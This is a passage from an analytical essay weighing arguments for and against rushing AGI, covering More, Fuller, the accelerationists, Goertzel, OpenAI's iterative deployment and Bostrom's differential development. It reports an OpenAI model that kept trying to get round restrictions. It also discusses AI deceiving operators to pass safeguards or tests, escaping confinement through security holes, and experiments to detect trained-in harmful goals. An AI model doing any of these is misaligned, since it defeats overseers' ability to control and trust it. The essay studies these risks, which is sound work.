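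Sunstein himself partly accepts this. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he supports special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. For irreversible harms whose size and likelihood regulators don't know, he recommends paying now for an "option" to prevent the harm later. For example, a government might require chip makers to include a mechanism for shutting down a very large AI system, without yet deciding to shut anything down.

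Sunstein's *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives three reasons for treating catastrophes differently. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits long after they have left office. And sometimes nobody can put a probability on the outcome, which makes ordinary cost-benefit analysis hard.

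The narrower principle, like Martin Peterson's rule against any chance of extinction, fails when every option, including refusal, might lead to a catastrophe. Supporters of AGI therefore have a good reason to argue that refusing to build it is dangerous on the same scale as building it.

### Existential risk against existential opportunity

More makes roughly this argument. In 2023 he published an article on AI titled "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity", and returned to the theme in an online debate with Yudkowsky and two other veterans of the Extropians' list on 9 January 2026. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), he stressed the risk of not using AGI, because everyone alive is dying of ageing and AGI could help prevent it.

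Ageing kills every individual but does not end humanity, because people have children, so it is not an existential risk by Bostrom's definition. An 80-year-old who cared only about her own survival might accept a 10% chance of extinction in return for a 90% chance of a cure for ageing, since she will soon die anyway. Her granddaughter has much more to lose from the same gamble, and if it ended in extinction, future generations would never be born. More's argument is strong if only people now alive count, but much weaker if the future of the species counts too.

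The futurist David Wood, who admires More, replied to the 2023 article within weeks. In *The rise of AI*, Wood (2023) objects that the article implies people have only two choices, either to fear advanced AI and try to stop it or to appreciate its benefits and hurry to get them. There are clearly others. Aguirre would stop one kind of AI and allow the rest. Researchers could also use biotechnology and specialised AI to treat ageing, which might deliver much of what More wants without AGI. More would have to show that such routes are much slower or unlikely to work.

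Wood also objects that risks add up and that ruin is different from harm, a position close to that of Taleb and colleagues. More wrote his principle with chemicals, crops and medicines in mind. It treats severity as a matter of degree and has no separate rule for a loss that nobody survives.

### Fuller's view of risk as opportunity

The sociologist Steve Fuller goes much further than More. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a transhumanist think tank, he criticizes Bostrom for treating existential risk as a threat rather than an opportunity. Fuller thinks that a catastrophe is much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it, and that severe disruption gives the survivors a chance to pursue ideals that ordinary politics would block.

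Fuller recommends the method of Herman Kahn, a RAND Corporation analyst who wrote nuclear war scenarios in the 1950s and 1960s. Kahn's method was to imagine that some disasters had already happened and redesign the world so that life could carry on. Fuller traces the internet to the US Defense Department's wish to keep scientists in contact during an attack. He compares the process to a vaccine, which turns a danger into a benefit.

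But on Fuller's own account, the internet came from people preparing for a nuclear war that never happened, and preparing for a disaster is a precaution. The example supports backup systems and shelters, which hardly anyone opposes, but not taking a larger chance of the disaster itself. Fuller also borrows "antifragility", the capacity to gain from shocks, from Taleb, but Taleb wants near-certainty of safety where a shock could destroy everything.

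Fuller has a more radical reason for being calm about superintelligence. He thinks humanity's essence is its mind, which might do better outside the human body, and he criticises Bostrom for drawing too sharp a line between people and machines. If machines carried on what matters about people, the end of the biological species might not be a loss. But this needs a good deal of argument. Bostrom's calculating machine, for example, has no human aims, so it would be odd to call it a continuation of humanity. Fuller concedes that the people who fail to survive such a transition might not see it as a success.

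### The accelerationists

More recent advocates of speed call themselves accelerationists. Their best-known text is the investor Marc Andreessen's "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023). The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted anonymously as "Beff Jezos" and started the computing company Extropic, largely founded the movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. According to Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, Verdon describes e/acc as a framework that others can adapt, so its supporters do not all hold the same views. People often treat four of their claims as one, but a person could accept any one and reject the rest.

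**Markets correct errors.** Andreessen writes that more technology can solve any material problem, whether nature or technology caused it, and expects competition to produce the solutions. The American libertarian magazine Reason praised OpenAI in 2023 for learning by trial and error, because getting AI right in one shot "would require superhuman foresight". At the January 2026 debate, Yudkowsky's opponents argued for several layers of imperfect safeguards, each of which might catch what the others miss.

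Markets are good at correcting errors that customers notice. If a phone catches fire, people stop buying it. Markets are worse at correcting harm to bystanders. Companies sold leaded petrol for decades until governments banned it. Markets cannot correct an error that kills all their customers. Layers of safeguards are a better answer to such errors, but they help only if they fail independently. An AI that could get past one safeguard by deceiving its operators might get past the others in the same way.

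**Delay causes deaths.** Andreessen calls it a form of murder when people die because an AI that would have saved them was delayed. *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century* gives the example of the RTS,S malaria vaccine, which spent 23 years in clinical trials. The World Health Organization (WHO) accounted for six of those years, after other regulators had approved the vaccine. An earlier trial had recorded more cases of meningitis among vaccinated children, and the WHO wanted to find out whether the vaccine was the cause. It was not the cause, and children died of malaria during the delay.

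This is a good argument about vaccines, because doctors could measure the benefit of RTS,S and could have stopped giving it if it had proved harmful. The developers of a first AGI could do neither. Delaying AGI may still cause deaths, but that has to be weighed against the chance that haste would cause more, and calling delay murder does not help with the comparison.

Accelerationists see central control as the greater danger and distrust anyone powerful enough to halt a technology everywhere. Yudkowsky gave them some grounds for this in January 2026, when he proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply. He would consider the treaty a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war. Other participants preferred widely distributed defences, including vaccines against engineered diseases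 and "lawyer bots" against harmful AI.

The fear of central control is reasonable, because an agency that could stop any AI project in the world could abuse that power. But unrestricted development could also concentrate power, as Aguirre fears, if a few companies owned all the most powerful AI systems. An accelerationist who calls central control the *greater* danger also has to compare it with extinction. People have overthrown many tyrannies, but one that could never fall would count as an existential risk under Bostrom's definition. The accelerationist therefore has to show that restrictions on AI would lead to a permanent tyranny.

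**Progress is inevitable.** Verdon and others argue from physics that the universe favours forms of life and civilisation that capture more and more energy, so people may as well help it along. A Mindplex writer who places himself firmly in the "hardline pro-AI camp" likewise says that the future belongs to AGI and that people must accept this.

The claim that AGI is inevitable is hard to reconcile with the claim that slowing AI causes deaths, because regulators who cannot slow AI cannot cause deaths that way. The more modest claim that somebody will eventually build AGI, whatever governments do, may be true, but it leaves open whether that takes five years or fifty. The extra time could matter a great deal to anyone trying to make AGI safe. On the page *Human AI*, the organisers of the January debate accuse Yudkowsky of treating speculation as prediction, but the same criticism applies to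 anyone who is certain that AGI must come.

Some accelerationists also disagree with their critics about what would count as a disaster. Memia's *Symbiotic extropianism acc* quotes an e/acc text that declares "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Someone who holds this view could agree with Yudkowsky about the probability of human extinction and still want to build, because she would be content for machines to replace humans. Most people would not be content with that, and they have not agreed to take the risk.

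Critics have questioned how deeply e/acc disagrees with effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about extinction from AI. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* describes both as thin philosophical cover for the technology industry's usual impulses. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* argues that the two movements want almost the same future. If so, they disagree mainly about how likely pursuing that future is to kill everyone, which is at least partly a question of fact.

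### Proportion when the possible loss is everyone

Unlike these versions of accelerationism, More's principle contains a test that a restriction can pass. Would a restriction on AGI pass it?

Suppose the virus in the liver therapy could spread from person to person, and there were a one in 10,000 chance that it would mutate and kill everyone. With eight billion people alive, that is 800,000 deaths on average. The therapy saves 60 children a year, so it would take more than 13,000 years to save that many. A regulator who followed More's first draft, under which measures should match the probability and magnitude of the harm, would ban this version of the therapy.

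Other parts of More's text also favour strictness here. He lets regulators discount a harm if people can adapt to it, but nobody can adapt to extinction. He gives priority to irreversible harms. His advice to let people make their own trade-offs cannot apply, because a family that accepted the contagious therapy would be accepting it for everyone else.

But the seventh component allows a restriction only if the harm has a *significant* probability as well as severity. A one in 10,000 chance of extinction may not count as significant, in which case the regulator would never consider that eight billion lives are at stake. The sixth component causes a similar problem. Nobody would survive to prove that a threat causes extinction, so extinction always ranks below threats that have already killed people. More is wrong to say that putting more certain threats first gives the highest expected value,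 because a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths is worse on average than 50 certain deaths.

The sensible fix is to drop the separate threshold for probability and weigh probability and severity together, so that a small chance of very severe harm is enough to justify action. This keeps most of what More wants, because a restriction would still have to be narrow and have a review date. For example, it would be better to ban contagious therapies than all gene therapy, or to limit the few most powerful AI systems than all software. With AGI, however, the possible benefits are also enormous, so the case for restriction may be less clear than it is for the virus.

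The burden of proof remains a problem even after this repair. The regulator could calculate the deaths from her virus, but nobody can calculate the chance that an AGI would end humanity. Under More's first component, the people who want a restriction lose if they cannot make their case. This default is often tolerable for an ordinary medicine, because the next few patients will show who was right and doctors can stop the treatment. It is much harder to defend for a technology that might kill everyone the first time it goes wrong.

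## The case for building early systems and learning from them

People who disagree about the burden of proof mostly agree that the evidence about AGI is poor. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks the way to get better evidence is to build weak AGI systems and study them. In *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) criticised the institute, which Yudkowsky had helped to found, although the institute had helped fund his project, OpenCog, and made him its Director of Research.

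Goertzel wrote the essay, which IEET also published, after readers of his blog told him they hoped OpenCog would fail. One wrote that anyone who went ahead with an AGI while "not 100% sure that it's safe" was committing the Holocaust. This is the most extreme form of bet-your-species confidence, since nobody could be that sure of anything. Goertzel doubted that the commenter belonged to the Singularity Institute, but he did attribute to its researchers what he called the "Scary Idea", that developing advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He agrees that AGI could kill everyone, but not that it probably will.

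### Four premises and Goertzel's answers

Goertzel could not find a clear statement of the argument for the Scary Idea, so he put one together himself from four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon lose all respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
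4. A hard takeoff that starts from an AGI without proven safety will very probably produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel finds the first premise plausible but irrelevant, because nobody plans to build a random mind. He wants to give an AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human way of thinking, and then raise it among people. He called such systems our "mind children" in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

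This is a good answer to arguments based on randomly chosen minds. But developers can also try to build a friendly mind and fail, and they might not notice while the system is weak. Similarly, two employees may both work hard during their probation, one because she likes the job and the other because she wants to be trusted with access to the safe so she can steal from it.

Goertzel also suspects that intelligence and kindness tend to go together, noting that mammals are both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles. Bostrom had proposed the opposite, the "orthogonality thesis", under which more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), a written debate with Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, Goertzel grants that this may be true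 in principle but doubts it in practice. He thinks a superintelligence told only to calculate the digits of pi would probably drift towards some less idiotic goal. Muehlhauser could not see why it would, since a system that wants to calculate pi has a reason to keep that goal if changing it would mean calculating fewer digits.

Muehlhauser's argument seems stronger. Mammals may be compassionate because evolution favored those that were good at caring for their young and living in groups, rather than because they are intelligent. Some very intelligent people feel no empathy. On LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky started, one participant in a discussion of Goertzel's essay argued that even a selfish AGI would do better in the long run by cooperating with people. Economists do hold that a country can gain from trading with a less productive one, but others in the discussion noted that this assumes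 the stronger party can't replace the weaker one with something better. Farmers, for example, replaced plough horses with tractors even though the horses could still do the work.

In Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a recorded debate about whether AI will end humanity, Goertzel says he has tried to convince himself that a superintelligence would become compassionate even if it "starts off kind of nasty", but hasn't quite managed to.

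He answers the second premise by arguing that human values have changed throughout history and already take many forms, so they are fairly robust. But everyone who held those values had a human brain and body, so their variety is little evidence of how robust they would be in a machine. Some LessWrong commenters thought he had also misidentified the difficulty. They worried less that an AGI would lose human values than that programmers would never instill them properly.

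Goertzel has no strong sense of how probable the fourth premise is. He expects the probability to depend on features of the AGI that researchers can identify only by experimenting. This is a fair reply to someone who says disaster is highly likely, but it shouldn't reassure anyone much.

Goertzel won one clear concession. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he asks the institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously or admit that it is an intuition. Muehlhauser replies that the idea is a common view at the institute but that nobody has published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction. He promises to write up whatever he still believes after working through the argument. Thirteen years later, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose company Mechanize works on automating jobs with AI, still complained that their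 critics had no standard argument for them to answer, though they thought Yudkowsky and Soares's book came closest.

### How fast a takeoff might be

The third premise matters most to Goertzel's proposal, because a hard takeoff would leave little time to learn from early systems.

Suppose an AGI takes a year to design a better one, which then designs a better one, and so on for ten rounds. If every round takes a year, people have ten years to observe the process. If each round takes half as long as the one before, the total stays under two years, however many rounds follow. If each round takes twice as long, because the easy improvements come first, the ten rounds take more than a thousand years. The speed depends on whether the designers improve faster than the problems get harder, and nobody has observed enough rounds to know.

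In 2010, Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but did not know how to estimate the odds. He thought one was very unlikely before an AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent person, and he expected fairly gradual progress up to that point. Researchers would therefore have plenty of weaker systems to study first.

He is more definite about what comes next in the debate with Shapira, where he expects human-level AGI around 2029 and a massive increase in capability six to twelve months later. He thinks an AGI could make itself ten or a hundred times more efficient on the same machines just by rewriting its own software, and that better chips would follow. He predicts six months rather than a week mainly because he supposes an AGI would be cautious about altering itself, as a person would be about taking a soldering iron to her own brain.

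This forecast is compatible with the 2010 essay, but it makes the proposal harder to carry out. Scientists would have to finish most of the work before human-level AGI arrived, because a year is very little time to run experiments, agree on a theory and decide what to do. They would also have to draw conclusions from systems less capable than those that worried them.

### Whether anyone could prove an AGI safe

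Goertzel's other reason for building early systems is that he doubts anyone can produce the proof his opponents want.

A mathematical proof shows what follows from its assumptions. A proof about a real machine has to assume something about the physical world, and physicists have revised their theories of it several times. Goertzel adds that no proof could rule out aliens who are waiting for us to reach an IQ of 333 before they eat us. He uses this silly example to make the point that a proof covers only the dangers people thought to include.

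Goertzel also thinks "safety" is too vague to prove anything about. Proving that a system will always pursue a goal requires an exact statement of that goal. A surgical robot that strictly obeyed the rule "never cause a person's death" might refuse every operation, since any operation could kill the patient. A rule that allowed some risk would have to specify how much, for whose benefit and with whose consent, and people disagree about all of these. Goertzel thinks an AGI would learn human values better by living among people, but no one can guarantee what it would learn that way.

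His last doubt is about computing power. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that he thought might provably keep its original goals, but it would need far too much computation to be practical. A system with realistic computing power has to take shortcuts, and he strongly suspects, based on neuroscience and his own design work, that this makes any highly intelligent system partly unpredictable.

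The physicist Max Tegmark later asked for the kind of proof that Goertzel thinks impossible. Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, said that trying to prevent harm is not enough against a superintelligent adversary, so the laws of physics should make the harm impossible. Goertzel's objection about assumptions applies here. It is weaker against a narrow claim, such as that a machine cannot send a signal through an unconnected cable, because the physics of cables is unlikely to change. Proofs of many narrow claims could make a system safer without anyone having to define safety as a whole. Goertzel remained unconvinced, and in May 2024 wrote a post titled "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept".

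### Between hoping and proof

Even if Goertzel is right about proof, developers should not necessarily go ahead with whatever they have. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter described a continuous range between building an AI and hoping for the best, and waiting for a formal proof that it is friendly. The commenter agreed that a complete proof was probably infeasible, because nobody had proved anything about a system that complex and the proof would be as likely to contain mistakes as the program. But the commenter thought developers could still move towards the cautious end of the range, whereas AI researchers at the time tended to publish everything and take no precautions.

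Yudkowsky also wanted a narrower proof than the one Goertzel attacked. He explained on LessWrong that the AI would have to prove to itself, before changing its own code, that the change would preserve its values. He was not asking its designers to prove that it could never do harm. The AI's proof would still be very hard, but Goertzel's objection about aliens would not apply to it.

In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser compares the approach with writing autopilot software (MIRI is the Singularity Institute's later name). He says that engineers who build safety-critical systems choose a different architecture from the start because they want certain guarantees about what the system will do, rather than writing the quickest program that flies the plane and then looking for ways to make it safe. The comparison supports doing some design in advance, but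 it also slightly supports Goertzel's view, because engineers learned which guarantees an autopilot needs partly from earlier aircraft, including ones that crashed.

### Build, study, then decide

Goertzel's early systems would include artificial toddlers, video game characters, scientists' helpers and robot butlers. Researchers would study how these systems think and how they behave towards people. Scientists would then use the results, together with theory, to try to reach a solid account of how intelligence and ethics develop in machines. Humanity would then decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the human race and stop AGI or other technologies from going wrong.

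He therefore accepts that pausing might turn out to be right, unlike people who want to build regardless of the evidence. But near the end of the essay he says that the human race will not voluntarily halt technological progress. If so, pausing isn't really an option. He could reply that people won't stop for a speculation but might stop for a well-tested theory. This reply draws support from his remark in the dialogue that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, but getting someone else's project banned takes an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria.

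This is about right as a description of how democracies treat most inventions. It does not show that they should treat AGI the same way, because most inventions put far fewer people at risk.

Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon had suggested that the Nanny's builders would need to know how to keep its goals fixed while it radically changed itself, which is much of what they would need to know to build a safe superintelligence. Goertzel replied that a Nanny could be much more intelligent than humans without being designed to rewrite itself. Muehlhauser thought any advanced AI would want to improve itself, because it could then achieve its goals better. Either way, a machine powerful enough to stop every dangerous project on Earth would be very hard to switch off if it went wrong, so its builders would need about as much evidence of its safety as they would for the superintelligence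 it might replace.

Goertzel says he worries more about "nasty humans" misusing early AGIs than about hard takeoffs. He admits that the proposal increases this danger, since it gives such people access to more early AGIs. He accepts the danger partly because he thinks people will need AGI to protect them from other technologies, and partly because waiting would lead to more deaths.

### "Better safe than sorry"

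Goertzel says his arguments with the institute's supporters tended to go the same way. In 2010, Salamon told a class Goertzel was teaching at Rutgers University that a superhuman AGI without an explicit theory of friendliness would almost surely destroy humanity. When he asked why, she gave the argument about random minds. He replied that nobody was building a random mind. She said he must at least admit a non-zero risk, and that with such high stakes it was "better safe than sorry".

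Goertzel calls this way of arguing intellectually dishonest, and he has a point. Someone who says that disaster is almost certain should defend that claim or withdraw it. But a case for precaution may need only the weaker claim. Defenders of that claim on LessWrong distinguished it from Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. They had in mind a risk of about 1%, and things with a 1% chance happen all the time.

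The weaker claim cannot show how much caution is enough, or that stopping is safer than going on. Both depend on the size of the risk, which Goertzel does not estimate. When Shapira asks him for the probability that AI will end humanity, he jokingly answers "π percent", because he thinks there is no rational way to estimate it. When Shapira offers him an imaginary dial that would double the speed of everyone's AI research, he says he would turn it up, because he expects his own group to reach AGI first. He has a weak basis for that choice if he cannot estimate the risk to everyone that it would bring closer.

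### Gradual release

AI companies have adopted something like Goertzel's method, though they learn from commercial products rather than childlike AGIs. In what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", the company releases a system, watches how people use and misuse it, fixes what goes wrong and applies the lessons to the next system. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to adapt and write regulations, and lets them learn while the stakes are relatively low.

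OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) makes the argument depend on the speed of progress. The company once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, developers could prepare only by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need, as practice. OpenAI says it treated GPT-2 this way. It announced the language model in February 2019 and at first withheld it for fear of misuse. The company now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, each of which can teach developers how to make the next one safe.

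Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the statement but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way", Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, starting with the smallest version. That looks like an early example of cautious, gradual release.

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Our principles* that the worry about GPT-2 was misplaced in retrospect, and called iterative deployment "one of the most important things we've figured out". GPT-2 did turn out to be fairly harmless, but OpenAI could not have known that when it decided to hold the model back, and the nine-month delay had little downside. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, Altman also accepts that there may be phases in which OpenAI has to solve safety problems with governments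 and other developers before it can move forward. He therefore agrees that learning by release has a limit, but this leaves open how anyone would recognise it.

After two years of giving outside developers access to its models, OpenAI reported in *Language model safety and misuse* that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. Planning every safeguard in advance would have meant spending much of the effort on the wrong dangers.

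### Whether the lessons carry over

Critics of gradual release object that lessons from weak systems may not hold for strong ones. Steady progress can still produce a sudden change in danger. Suppose an AI gets slightly better each month at finding holes in computer security. For two years it finds none in the system that confines it, and its developers have no trouble. When it did find one, they would have learned very little from those two years about what it would do once it could get out.

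OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a mild example involving a model that can work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when a restriction blocked them, whereas this one often kept trying to get round it. The company's existing tests missed the problem, but staff noticed it during limited internal use. They paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access.

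OpenAI concludes that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", and in one respect it did. No one had to prove in advance what the model would do, and the staff learned something they could not have learned from the old tests. But the episode also supports the critics, because tests that had worked for weaker models failed as soon as a new ability appeared. The staff could correct the mistake because the model was still weak enough for them to pause. With a much more capable system they might not be able to, which is what worries Yudkowsky.

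### What would count as evidence

Good behaviour by a weak AI is evidence of safety only if a dangerous AI would be less likely to behave well. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new system has dangerous goals, and that a safe system passes a certain test 99% of the time. If a dangerous system would pass only 10% of the time, a pass cuts the chance of danger from 10% to about 1%. If a dangerous system would hide its goals and pass 90% of the time, a pass cuts the chance only to about 9%, but a failure still raises it to about 53%, because safe systems rarely fail. Early systems can therefore provide useful warnings even when their good behaviour is only weak evidence of safety.

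This makes it harder for people who want to halt AI development to say what would change their minds. A LessWrong post reproduced Barnett and colleagues' essay under the title *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, and the charge of unfalsifiability is partly fair against anyone who treats bad behaviour as proof of danger and good behaviour as a trick. A fair answer would name a test that a deceptive system could not easily pass. For example, one team could secretly train a harmful goal into some models but not others, and a second team could try to identify the harmful ones by examining their internal workings. If the second team kept succeeding as the models grew more capable, Yudkowsky and Soares should become less worried, because people would be gaining the kind of understanding that the two say is missing.

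Supporters of gradual release should be willing to make predictions. If lessons carry over, developers should be able to use one model to predict, in writing, how the next will misbehave. OpenAI has apparently begun to try this. According to gentic.news, OpenAI researchers used 1.3 million real conversations to forecast the faults of new models, and recorded their predictions for GPT-5.4 before they saw how it behaved in use. The site reports a 92% success rate in predicting error trends in GPT-5, but this is a second-hand account and the jump from one version to the next is small. Success across several large jumps would be much stronger evidence. Repeated surprises, especially from faults that developers thought they had repaired, would count against releasing the next system.

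Goertzel and Muehlhauser also disagree about whether more intelligent systems would abandon a pointless goal, which researchers could test directly. They could train a series of increasingly capable systems to calculate pi, for example, and give each one the chance to change its goal. Goertzel should expect the more intelligent systems to drift towards something more sensible, while Muehlhauser should expect them to keep the goal and get better at protecting it. On LessWrong's page for the second part of the dialogue, one commenter argued that the burden of proof lies with whoever claims that we can infer anything about a system's goals from its intelligence. This experiment would be more useful than settling who has the burden of proof, and researchers could run it on systems too weak to do any harm.

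## The case for developing protective technologies first

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom suggested that people could reduce existential risk by changing the order in which technologies arrive. He doubted that anyone could stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but he thought people could affect how fast technologies develop and sometimes which comes first. His policy, which he called "differential technological development", was to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangers of other technologies.

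For biotechnology, Bostrom wanted more research into vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and wanted biological weapons delayed as long as possible. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the means to attack. He considered advances roughly neutral if they helped attackers and defenders equally.

Suppose scientists are eight years from making it cheap to build an artificial plague and twelve years from a vaccine factory that could stop one. The world would be vulnerable for four years. Halting all biological research for ten years would delay both without shortening the gap. Extra funding that brought the factory forward by four years would close it. If all biological research went twice as fast, the gap would shrink to two years, though people would also have less time to prepare.

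### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a version of this policy that favours speed. His essay "My techno-optimism" came out in November 2023, a few weeks after Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but thinks it matters a great deal which technologies people accelerate. He called his view "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential.

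Buterin wants technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, without putting one authority in charge of everyone's safety. Cleaner indoor air is a good example. A filter in a school's ventilation system removes both natural and engineered viruses, is of little use to a terrorist, and doesn't require anyone to monitor the pupils. It would be worth having even if there were never an engineered pandemic.

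Most projects are harder to approve than air filters. Buterin also worries about superintelligence, and in a January 2025 follow-up, "d/acc: one year later", he considered what governments should do if it were about to arrive before the defences were ready. He suggested legal liability first and, if that was not enough, a way to pause most of the world's large-scale computing. So even a version of the policy that favours speed may need a way to slow development.

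### AGI as protection against other dangers

Bostrom included superintelligence among the technologies worth having early. He thought people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that it could reduce other dangers, for example by shortening the time between the first dangerous nanomachines and adequate defences. He thought that developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

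Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology has a 10% chance of killing everyone, superintelligence has a 20% chance, and a superintelligence that turned out well would remove the danger from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity must survive both, and its chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. If superintelligence comes first, the chance is 80%. But if hurrying to build superintelligence first raises its risk to 30%, the chance of survival falls to 70%, which is worse than if nanotechnology had come first. Bostrom's argument therefore supports building superintelligence first only if people can do so without making it much more dangerous.

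Goertzel similarly claims that AGI may be the best protection against nanotechnology and biotechnology. His AGI Nanny would be a protective technology in this sense, but it would be very hard to switch off. A specialised AI that designs vaccines would protect people from fewer threats, but it would be much less dangerous if it went wrong. Anyone who wants AGI for protection has to explain why a collection of specialised systems would not be enough.

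### Yudkowsky's race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky once wanted to build AI as fast as possible for this reason. In March 1999, aged 19, he told the Extropians' list that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". He thought the most realistic date for an AI that could improve itself beyond human intelligence was 2020, but he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. The earliest dates he thought possible were 2003 for the war and 2006 for his own AI project, Elisson. He did not say how much of the risk to humanity came from nanotechnology, but it was the cause he expected.

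In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) expected nanotechnology to arrive before the self-improving AI that could protect against its dangers, so he wanted to speed up AI. He set a target of 2010 for building it and said that 2005 would be better. He also considered other routes to superhuman intelligence, such as copying a human mind into a computer, but he put that at 2040 and thought it much harder to speed up. In case nanotechnology came first, he suggested preparing survival stations in space and designing an AI in advance that could run on the far more powerful computers nanotechnology would make possible. He also wanted to preserve knowledge of AI, perhaps in Australia, so that survivors of a nuclear war could start again.

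Yudkowsky expected disaster mainly because he believed, as he stated in August 1999, that it is "vastly easier to build nanoweapons than shields". He expected powerful organisations to race for these weapons and use them for blackmail or attack as soon as they had them. Yet he admitted in the *Plan* that he found it hard to picture how the world would descend into chaos. He had found no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, or of how long each would take.

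Yudkowsky called the way superintelligences would treat people a "fifty-fifty coinflip", but he thought the chance of a good result was about ten times as large as the chance of all other happy outcomes combined. A list member signing as den Otter replied that Yudkowsky overestimated nanotechnology, which den Otter called "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", and underestimated superintelligence. Yudkowsky answered that he would rather take his chances on a superintelligence being benevolent than face "ravenous goo".

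The choice was reasonable if his estimates were right. If nanotechnology had a 90% chance of killing everyone, even waiting for a perfectly safe AI would leave humanity only a 10% chance of surviving, and a coin flip would be much better. But if nanotechnology had a 10% chance of killing everyone and a more careful AI had a 20% chance, waiting would give humanity the same 72% chance of surviving as before, and the coin flip would be much worse. So his plan depended heavily on his estimate of the danger from nanotechnology, which he found hard to picture.

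No such war had come by 2015, and nobody had built the assemblers needed to fight one. The missed forecast of disaster is only weak evidence against him, because he had allowed a 30% chance of survival. His forecast of the technology did much worse. In the *Plan* he had given nanotechnology a roughly 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, and he had since moved his estimate earlier. Another list member, Billy Brown, had told him in 1999 that humanity had a very good chance of surviving even without an early AI.

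### What Yudkowsky changed his mind about

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Raised in Technophilia*, traces the mistake to his reaction when he first saw, in about 1997 or 1998, that nanotechnology might cause extinction. He had already been planning to build AI quickly because he expected wonderful things from technology. The discovery should have made him rethink his other conclusions. Instead, he kept the plan and began justifying it by saying that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology.

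In another essay from the same month, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky describes looking back in late 2002 at his 1997 AI proposal. He had come to think that developers must work out how to make an AI friendly before they build it. In the comments, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected that anyone who did this would probably be beaten by someone who didn't. Yudkowsky replied that researchers could not see what the problem required until they stopped thinking about their rivals and "the ticking clock". Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, added that getting somewhere faster was pointless unless you knew that your plan led to a good outcome.

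In 1999 Yudkowsky's whole argument for rushing AI was that the threat of nanotechnology left little time. His 2008 essay criticises only the decision to rush, and still treats nanotechnology as a possible cause of extinction. He now wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, which puts him much closer to den Otter's view of which technology is more dangerous.

Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, complains that, as far as he knows, Yudkowsky has never publicly taken the failed nanotechnology forecast into account, though Yudkowsky has disowned his work from before 2003. Garfinkel admits that he picked bad predictions on purpose, and stresses that Yudkowsky was only about 20. His age is a fair excuse for the forecast, but it doesn't justify the plan. Rushing one dangerous technology to get ahead of another requires good estimates of when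 both will arrive and how dangerous each will be, whereas air filters can be installed without such estimates.

### Protection without a single guardian

In the Foresight Institute paper *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), Peterson, Miller and Duettmann look for protection that does not rely on one powerful guardian. They pair each distant danger with a nearer one. They treat an attack with a biological virus as one kind of attack possible with nanotechnology, because biotechnology and advanced nanotechnology both use molecular machines. Similarly, they treat today's cyberattacks as a small subset of what AGIs could do.

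A world that was safe from nanotechnology would also be safe from engineered viruses, and a world that was safe from AGI would also be safe from hackers. The reverse does not follow, since a vaccine against every virus would not stop a machine that eats soil. But work on the nearer dangers is useful in itself, and it gives people practice in building institutions they might need later. It would also have been useful in 1999, whichever of the later technologies came first.

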